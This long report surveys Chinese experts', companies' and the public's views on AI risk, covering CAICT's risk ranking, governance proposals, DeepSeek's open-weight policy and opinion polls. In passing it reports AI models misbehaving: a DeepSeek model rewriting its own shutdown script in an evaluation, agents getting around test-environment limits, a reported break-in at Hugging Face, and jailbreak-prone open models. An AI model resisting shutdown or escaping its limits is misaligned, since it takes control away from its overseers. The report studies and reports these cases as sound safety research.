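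Qian relies on statements by prominent people, which can't show what share of Chinese scientists agree. Some of these people have other reasons to favour robots, because China is short of advanced chips and strong in manufacturing. The pattern does also appear in CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, which describes developers who expect input from the whole range of human activity to bring about AGI. Other experts consider the whole question a distraction. According to Qian's summary, Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said that spreading practical AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI.

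### How urgent is it compared with other risks?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the industry ministry MIIT's think tank, and it helps set standards and tests models. In a November 2025 report, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The report weighs each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarises the result roughly as follows.

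| Priority | CAICT's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology | AGI becoming self-aware or escaping control |
| Low | Limited reach, or no threat yet to the physical world | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage |

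CAICT therefore ranks a potentially extreme harm below a chatbot that leaks data. A planner who multiplied harm by probability might well reverse that order. CAICT's method favours risks that people can already observe. This makes some sense for an institute that designs tests, since it is hard to test a system that doesn't exist, but it works less well for a danger that might leave no time to prepare after it first appears. CAICT seems aware of this, because it also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

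The same report included much more practical work on cyber misuse. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed those risks before. Xiao Xi of Jilin University would presumably object to the omission too, having warned that models with their safeguards removed make dangerous biological material easier to obtain and reconstruct.

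The report's four authors come from CAICT, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and an AI industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, so it reflects more than one researcher's opinion. It lists failures of value alignment (AI not keeping to human values) among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. But CAICT's testing seems to have moved away from such questions. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' appetite for power and hostility to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (models making things up).

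Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, ranks the risks differently from CAICT. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue named three kinds of risk: malicious use, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole. Xue called loss of control "the most concerning one" and said that it and malicious use had already begun to emerge. This contradicts the weakest part of CAICT's ranking, its estimate that loss of control is unlikely soon. CAICT made that estimate eight months before Xue's interview and the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have changed its view since.

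The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, also treats loss of control as a present concern. In May 2026 its researchers warned that losing control of AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence of how fast capabilities were advancing (Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Academics give the highest estimates of the stakes. For example, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, treats the risk from superintelligence as existential.

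### What should be done?

Zeng would rather slow down a little and make AI safe than rush, and wants an international body with the power to enforce rules. Zeng does not oppose powerful AI, and told the Sanders panel that a well-designed superintelligence could be "super altruistic" and live alongside people and animals. With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Zeng co-led an expert report for the World Internet Conference that proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

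Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, wants a similar power at home. Zhou's "safety valve" would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

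Most of the foreign policy scholars who wrote around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 proposed smaller steps. Concordia AI summarised several of their essays. Xiao Qian, at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement between China and the United States "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

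Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 understanding between China and the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sun would bring in Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that China and the United States therefore need red lines they can both accept. Sun also proposes joint work on non-military problems, including loss of control over AI agents, terrorism and deepfakes.

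Cai Cuihong, at Fudan, sets more conditions for cooperation. Cai says that both sides must share incident reports and testing methods, and that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. Cai would limit cooperation to high-risk matters, so that neither side can use AI security to justify restrictions on open models or scientific exchange, and insists that developing countries take part. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations were more inclined to start with just China and the United States, which they saw as the only countries with the resources to lead.

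These modest proposals seem to reflect what Xiao thinks governments might agree to, rather than a lack of concern. According to MIRI, Xiao urged the two countries in 2025 to rebuild trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI". Xue similarly looks for "safe zones" where the two countries' interests overlap, such as safety standards and technical protocols. In the July interview, Xue said that AI must never reach a stage where it improves itself without human engineers. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue explained the danger but didn't answer the question.

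Fu Ying and Zhou Bowen are often listed among Chinese experts who warn of catastrophe, but Zhou's recent statements are milder than Fu's. The label fits Fu, a former vice foreign minister, fairly well, since Fu called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In March, as chair of a new standards group, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026)). Zhou's support for preparation gives little indication of how likely Zhou thinks a catastrophe is.

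Some experts mainly want better engineering and domestic rules. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, Huang Wenhong, of a research institute affiliated with MIIT, recommended that companies use AI to defend against AI, treat every agent as a possible insider threat and restrict its privileges. Cao Jianfeng of Shenzhen University, writing in *Qunzhong*, wants developers to report serious accidents and signs of lost control, and wants people to keep the final say over decisions that affect life, liberty or major interests. Du Yanyong wrote in the same journal that nearly everyone supports stronger supervision of AI, but that people disagree about how strict it should be.

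### Safety talk as a way to hold China back

Many Chinese analysts judge American warnings about AI by what the speakers stand to gain, and Dario Amodei's September essay gave them much to cite. Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but also supported export controls on advanced chips and predicted that these and other measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that this was contradictory, since Amodei also admitted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

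Liu Dian, at Fudan's China Institute, argued that strict rules would slow competitors more than the leading companies, because established companies can afford safety tests and outside audits more easily than newcomers can. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the call to slow down came just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both spoke to Global Times for *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

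That article also gives the context for the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. So he was criticizing that claim, not dismissing the possibility that AI could escape control.

The suspicion predates Amodei's essay. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked an earlier Anthropic paper that advised Washington to slow China's AI development. Zhang argues in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that political analysts in Beijing look for American motives in company accounts and opinion polls, and so underestimate how sincerely people like Amodei hold their beliefs. Zhang traces this partly to a conspiratorial outlook from the Maoist decades. That may be so, but the stated aim of widening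 America's lead is reason enough for a Chinese reader to be suspicious.

A self-interested warning about AI can still be true. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, takes the risks seriously but argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that governments and companies define them to suit their own strengths. When Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, their companies become both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose talk of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong considers technical research and safeguards essential, but wants different systems of governance to compete and learn from each other, and so would be sceptical of a single comprehensive treaty.

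### How common is each view?

These essays and interviews don't show what share of Chinese experts holds each position. Analysts often turn to signatures, paper counts and press commentary instead. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment cited a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents as evidence that "China" shared Western concerns about extreme risks. This was reasonable evidence that the concerns had spread, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese experts as a whole thought.

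Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zeng also backed the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and told the Sanders panel that Xue had too. These signatures show that well-placed people in China hold such views and can express them in public. Zeng was still giving interviews to the *People's Daily* afterwards. But the signatories chose themselves, and nobody knows how many people in China saw the statements and declined to sign. Some may have declined because foreigners organised the statements. The same few names also recur, so adding up statements and leadership posts would count the same people many times. Zeng, Xue and Yao, for example, all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

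In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. The count shows how active the field was, but it doesn't measure how worried researchers were about AI, because they also choose topics that are funded or popular, and a safety paper can conclude that a risk is low. For example, Chinese researchers who tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks in 2025 concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. The figure is also out of date, and Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026.

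**Press commentary.** Newspapers show which opinions editors will print, and many similar articles may only mean that an opinion is convenient at the time. The *Global Times* quoted four analysts on the American slowdown proposals, and all four were critical. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the *Global Times* had already attacked Amodei's essay in an editorial, so it was unlikely to look for analysts who disagreed with its position. State media do print both sides of the wider argument. Early in 2026, China Daily and its Asian edition carried excerpts from Zeng and Peng's interview and a column, *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026), which argues that the pessimists are muddled. These articles show the range of permitted opinion but not how many experts hold each view.

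Experts' views are also hard to predict from where they work. Cai is deputy director of the Fudan University centre that published the report on existential risk, while Liu, who sees the slowdown proposals as a barrier to competitors, works elsewhere at the university.

Much of this material reaches English readers through Concordia AI, whose work and location affect what they see. It works on AI safety, so it has reason to look for people in China who care about the subject. It also takes part in the debate it reports on. According to its newsletter, its July 2026 forum included Zhou Bowen and Xue. Because it is based in Beijing, it has to work within the authorities' limits, so it is unlikely to publish harsh criticism of the Party's handling of AI or to translate everyone who voices it.

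Concordia AI's reporting is still valuable, particularly where it goes against the organisation's own interest. The organisation reported in full CAICT's low ranking of loss of control. It also pointed out that official summaries of the World Internet Conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, even though experts at the same conference were warning about human survival.

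## What Chinese AI companies and their engineers say

Chinese AI companies have more to lose than professors do by talking about risk, and they usually say less about it. The best way to find out what a company thinks is to compare its executives' remarks with what it publishes and what it does before releasing a model.

DeepSeek's record in 2025 shows that relying on one kind of evidence can be misleading. In September DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems for frontier risks. The sources were unnamed, and nobody outside the company learned what the evaluation covered. In December DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, and *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, objected that the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety first. Both accounts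 could be right, because outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a test or kept the results private.

### What executives say

The leaked remarks from the May 2026 investor meeting that Thompson cites are the best evidence that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, really wants to build AGI. Liang wasn't speaking for publication, so he had less reason to please regulators or foreign readers. But he was speaking to investors, who tend to like ambition.

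Thorbecke reports that Liang later co-authored a DeepSeek paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This is much milder than the American warnings about extinction. An engineer might use that word for an agent that merely cheats at its task, a problem DeepSeek was working on at about that time. The paper probably shows little more than that Liang was willing to put his name to a warning about agents.

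Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American research centre, told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, both say their goal is AGI. Other Chinese labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa says he is an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. If he is right, the companies are closer to the American labs on AGI than are the senior scientists who expect it to come through robots.

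Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation so that safety extends to the whole world and not just one country (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). A company could hold this view and still work on self-improving AI in the meantime.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", but he acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would benefit from faster AI development.

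Xu's premise also looks doubtful, since agents from both Chinese and American developers have already found ways around the limits of test environments. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic elements of a loss of human control were already appearing and were measurable.

### Liu Shengyu's essay

The frankest statement from inside a Chinese AI company in 2026 may be a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips. He published the post on WeChat in mid-September, just after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model. *Ingeniero de DeepSeek* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Business Insider's report, gives the post's title as, roughly translated, "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday".

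Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. In the extracts Zhang translated, he mourns the skill he has spent years perfecting and expects to become a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents. He writes that when everyone is so fixed on destroying themselves, he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He keeps working because he thinks that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career in the same way.

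Americans who say they can't slow down because China won't are making much the same argument. Someone who races only because others do might welcome an agreement that bound everyone to slow down, and Liu sounds more resigned than enthusiastic. But his distrust of the other side would be a serious obstacle.

Liu sees two possible futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI frees up enormous productive power and living standards rise. He breaks off there, saying he worries the passage won't get past the censors. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. Liu thinks the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everybody, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make that happen. Anthropic worries him most, and he writes that, "to put it dramatically", its control of the most advanced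 AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He says he has stayed at DeepSeek because releasing powerful models openly might make the second future a little less likely.

Liu's case for open weights is about who holds power, but it doesn't account for the hardware. Anyone can download a large model, but running it well takes a lot of expensive equipment. Open release therefore helps companies, universities and governments more than the ordinary people Liu has in mind, unless somebody also offers the model cheaply as a service. The passages in Zhang's translation also don't discuss what a criminal might do with a downloaded model.

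The essay drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to inews24 (2026), a Korean news site. Commenters on the blog and readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms where Chinese technology workers gather, overwhelmingly supported Liu. Zhang quotes some who praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision", others who dismissed Dario Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism, and a few who called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human". Prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the essay sympathetically. DeepSeek neither backed Liu in public nor asked him to take the post down.

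According to Zhang, Chinese technologists believed until recently that they and their American counterparts shared the same utopian hopes and business sense, but many now think that Americans in AI are simply hostile to China. Zhang's account seems plausible, though anyone who admired Anthropic had good reason not to say so among these peers.

Foreign headlines each emphasized a different part of the essay. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), a Spanish news agency report, led with the concentration of advanced AI in American hands. Blanco's headline was about AI catching up with Liu at work. The Korean headline was about Hitler and left out that much of the essay is about an engineer losing his craft. Liu wrote on 15 September that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was, and that the views were only his own.

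### What companies sign and publish

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary describes as a way to get companies to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crosses them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese government did not join the statement other governments issued at the same summit. A Chinese company can therefore make an international promise on AI safety when its government has stayed out of the parallel one. This independence is modest, since the commitments are voluntary and Beijing had signed a similar declaration at Bletchley the year before.

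Many more Chinese companies made promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed a pledge coordinated by China's AI Industry Alliance. According to an article on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, the pledge largely mirrors what companies elsewhere had promised. Some of the resemblance may be deliberate, because Chinese companies that want foreign customers benefit from sounding like their competitors. The signatures are better evidence of what the companies thought they should say than of how much testing they did.

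Few developers backed up such promises with published results. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. DeepSeek's first published safety evaluation appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It found that open models, including DeepSeek's own R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were especially easy to jailbreak, meaning that users could word prompts to get around their safeguards (Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*).

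Companies began to publish more in late 2026. Tencent released an 81-page system card describing the abilities and risks of its Hy4 model. The card included tests of frontier risks by outside evaluators, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

This was probably the Concordia AI evaluation that ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. If DeepSeek did pay for that test, it deserves some credit, because the result was unflattering.

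### What companies do

Actions require more of a company than statements do, but the motives behind them can be just as hard to judge. In September 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and carried out security reviews before letting anyone download the weights. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is fairly convincing evidence of concern because it made the product less useful to some customers. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. It may have kept that version closed for safety, but a company can also charge more for a model that nobody else can run.

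ByteDance's reported new department for AI data and safety is probably a smaller commitment to safety than it sounds. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team, and most of its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. Concordia AI listed a new ByteDance safety department among its news in October, two months after TechNode's report, though this may not be the same unit. In either case, ByteDance would have to be shown to let the department's staff delay a release before one could conclude that its priorities had changed.

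Some Chinese labs seem to rely on Americans for much of the harder safety research. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* offers some support, reporting that a researcher who trained AI agents said the team took some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American organisation that tests what AI agents can do. A lab like this may care about safety and still publish almost no original research on it.

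### Is it safe to release strong models openly?

Chinese companies have released many of their best models as open weights, and people in China disagree about how long this can safely continue. DeepSeek argues in its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, that open weights speed up academic research and innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It adds that defenders against cyberattacks can run the model on their own machines, and that other developers can build safety tools with it. Liu's fear that a few companies will control the best AI is another reason for releasing weights, and probably the one that matters most to engineers.

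There are also national reasons for releasing models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that people who build on it may come to view China more favorably. Officials let companies release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably did not consider the risk unacceptable.

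But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the download doesn't include the guardrails that run on the company's servers. In the shutdown test, DeepSeek's model misbehaved more than three times as often without those guardrails. Xiao Xi's warning about biological material and CAICT's tests of attack code both concern downloadable models. The American think tank CNAS (2026) adds that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so a developer may release a harmful model that passed its tests.

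In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS. The options went as far as barring public release. The focus on overseas access suggests that officials wanted at least partly to keep an advantage, because such a limit would do little to stop criminals in China from misusing the models. China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

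Under its policy, DeepSeek tries to keep most of the benefits of open release while withholding the riskiest models. The company will assess each model's risks in four separate areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It separates them because a model with average abilities overall could still be dangerous in one area. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its guardrails. It will then assign the model a tier in each area, which determines what else the company must do.

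| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Further conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Analysis showing an adequate safety margin below the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

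The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. This makes sense if the question is how much harm one more model adds, since a criminal can already download the strongest one available. It also means the standard can weaken without anyone deciding to lower it. Once one company releases a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek counts as L1 and is released under standard procedures. Several companies using the same rule could together raise the limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

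DeepSeek enforces its policy itself, relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk management policy"), a Yicai report by 刘 (2026), describes an ethics committee of at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety and legal teams but also from the model, product and operations teams. Outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary. DeepSeek does require the people who evaluate safety to be independent of those who manage releases. 刘 thinks it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to release an L3 model.

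### Why companies say more or less than they think

Experts told DIGITIMES that the authorities' vigilance about AI threats leads Chinese firms to keep their findings quiet, for fear of damaging market confidence. A company that publishes an alarming test result also reveals it to the agency that approves its products. Regulation may now start to encourage openness instead. In November 2026, officials announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a company that expects compulsory safety rules might prefer to publish its own rules first.

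Investors can give companies reasons to publicise risks or to keep quiet about them. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, says that American companies publish risk assessments partly to raise money. A frightening report can make a model look powerful. Chinese firms seem to expect such reports to scare investors, but they still advertise their ambition. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and has since announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Claims about self-improving AI on an earnings call are partly aimed at potential investors.

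Export controls make it awkward for executives to be frank about their chips or their models. Liang's remarks became material for an argument in Washington in July, when the newsletter Transformer ran an issue headlined *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Executives who admit that chip shortages hurt encourage Americans to keep the controls, and if they call their own company's model dangerous, they may encourage Beijing to restrict its sale abroad.

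National pride makes criticism of American companies popular and praise for them risky, especially because the government dismisses American calls for a slowdown. Yet Lingua Sinica's visitors found that every lab they saw in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai looked to Silicon Valley. Some technicians were building their models with Anthropic's Claude Code, which is blocked in China, and one wrote the prompts in English.

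## What surveys of the Chinese public show, and how far to trust them

Surveys usually find that people in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans or Europeans, and that they also want their government to regulate it. Several pollsters have found this since 2019 with differently worded questions, so the general pattern is probably right. The exact percentages are less reliable, because most recent polls reach only people who are online, and some respondents may not want to tell a stranger what they think about a subject that matters to the government.

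### A seven-country experiment on AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most detailed recent evidence. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, including 2,036 in China, through online panels run by the survey company Dynata. The other respondents were in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". They then chose between two imaginary proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

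Each proposal had three features, which a computer picked at random:

- its purpose, either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level of the rules, either national or international

Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. If respondents don't care about a feature, proposals that have it should win about half the time. If proposals from governments win more often than proposals from companies, respondents on average prefer that governments write the rules. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered a proposal's chance of winning, in percentage points.

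| Change to the proposal | China | United States | Germany | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +1.3 (could be chance) | +16.8 | +21.0 | +12.5 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +10.5 | +2.8 | +5.7 | +2.9 |
| International instead of national | −4.0 | +0.4 (could be chance) | +4.2 | +2.9 |

Chinese respondents cared more about having the government in charge than respondents in any other country surveyed. They barely distinguished between safety and innovation, unlike respondents in every other country except perhaps India. They were also the only group that clearly preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules.

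Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for AI in warfare, the area where support for international rules was highest in most other countries. A treaty on military AI might therefore be less popular in China than one on, say, AI in the workplace.

A difference of four points is small, though. Chinese respondents chose national proposals roughly 52% of the time and international ones 48%. The experiment also didn't specify a forum. Respondents read only that some rules would be "agreed internationally by many countries", and they may have imagined anything from a United Nations treaty to a group led by Washington.

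Adding up the effects gives the predicted popularity of a whole proposal. Among Chinese respondents, national rules that the government writes to promote safety would win about 58% of the time, and national rules that it writes to promote innovation would win about 57%. International rules that governments write to promote safety would win 54% of the time, compared with 60% among Americans. The least popular proposal in China, at 42%, is international rules that companies write to promote innovation. Any proposal from governments would beat any proposal from companies.

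When asked the simpler question of whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents gave the highest average rating of the seven countries, 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7. This ranking means little, because Britain's average of 5.54 is too close to tell which country is higher, and Chinese respondents rated every proposal they saw higher than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the high ratings to differences in how people use rating scales, so they rely mainly on the choices between pairs.

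The paper compares China's approach with the average preferences of citizens across all seven countries. It argues that the approach matches those preferences on government authority but diverges from them on international rules and, to some extent, on safety. The gap mostly disappears when China's approach is compared with Chinese respondents' own choices, because they too preferred national rules and hardly favoured safety over innovation. If they differ from their government at all, they may be less enthusiastic about the international governance that Chinese diplomats promote. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the Chinese public wants a cautious policy that its government refuses to provide.

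### Optimism about AI and fear for jobs

Chinese optimism about AI appeared in polls well before ChatGPT. In the first World Risk Poll, in 2019, only 9.4% of respondents in China thought AI would mostly harm their country over the next 20 years, the lowest share among 142 countries, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*. In the United States, 47.7% thought so.

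The polling company Ipsos later found a similar gap. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, cites a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks, against 35% of Americans. Opinion elsewhere may have moved closer to China's since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 59% across the countries in the Ipsos survey, up from 55% in 2024. It also notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China, which may not appear in the company's published reports, so these figures are harder to check.

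The Ipsos questions in the index are about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Most respondents probably think of translation apps, shopping recommendations or chatbots. Someone can enjoy all of these and still worry about a future system that nobody can shut down, so the poll is weak evidence of how people view the risk of losing control of AI.

People can be optimistic about AI in general and still worry about their own jobs. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of internet-using adults in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs. The share was about the same in the United States, even though Americans are much more pessimistic about AI overall, and was two-thirds in South Korea and India.

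The survey used the word "might", so a respondent who saw only a small chance of losing a job could reasonably agree. This makes it better evidence that the fear is common than that it is intense. The survey also didn't reach adults who don't use the internet, whose work may be quite different.

There is some indirect evidence that people across occupations worry about jobs. In the seven-country data, managers, manual workers and people without jobs didn't differ significantly in their support for regulation after controlling for other characteristics. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about displacement is therefore widely shared. But their question was about regulation in general, which people may want for reasons unrelated to employment.

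### What elite students thought in 2024

Corvino and Li ran their own survey in April 2024, of 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua. They recruited through "Treehole" forums, which are open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. The students' views are interesting because many of them will probably end up in influential jobs, but Corvino and Li warn against treating those views as the wider public's.

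About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and only 7.5% disagreed. Most (85.3%) also agreed that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government". These students evidently saw no conflict between enthusiasm for a technology and a wish to regulate it, though Americans often treat the two as opposites.

They were more divided about slowing down, with 43% opposing and 35% supporting a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. That is a fair amount of support from a group this optimistic, though well below the roughly 60% that the pollster YouGov had found among Americans a year earlier.

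An earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs, shows how much the wording matters. A general call for safety is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any drawbacks. In the survey, 91% of respondents supported a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services, but only 27% supported a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% wanted to pause all research on large models.

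The students thought AI was less likely than other disasters to cause human extinction, but a good many still considered extinction the most worrying risk from AI. Asked to rank likely causes of extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them a nearly identical question. Only 17% of the students thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy, which received 27%.

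60.7% of respondents disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Some may have misread it, since they had to disagree to support cooperation. The result is consistent with the seven-country experiment, because a person can think cooperation is necessary and still want each country to write its own rules.

The student survey took place more than two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the newer surveys also predate that incident, so none of them shows whether the events of the second half of 2026 changed many minds in China.

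### Who is missing from the samples

Sampling bias occurs when some kinds of people are more likely than others to be included in a survey. An online panel is a group of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small payment. In China, these panels contain too many young, urban and educated people and too few farmers, migrant workers and pensioners.

Survey companies try to correct for unrepresentative samples in two ways. They set quotas, for example by refusing more young men once they have enough. They also weight the answers, so that a respondent from an under-represented group counts as more than one person. Both methods work only for the characteristics a company chooses to measure. A 65-year-old villager who fills in online questionnaires for money may not think like the neighbours who don't. Quotas can also fall short. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang,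 2022) used them to make a sample of 1,602 people resemble China's internet users, but the sample was still younger and better educated than that population.

In the seven-country survey, 46% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree or expected to get one, far above the share in China as a whole. Only 11% were in the low-income group. Weighting made a modest difference. No Chinese respondent had a weight below 0.75, so those who had or expected a degree must still have made up at least a third of the weighted sample.

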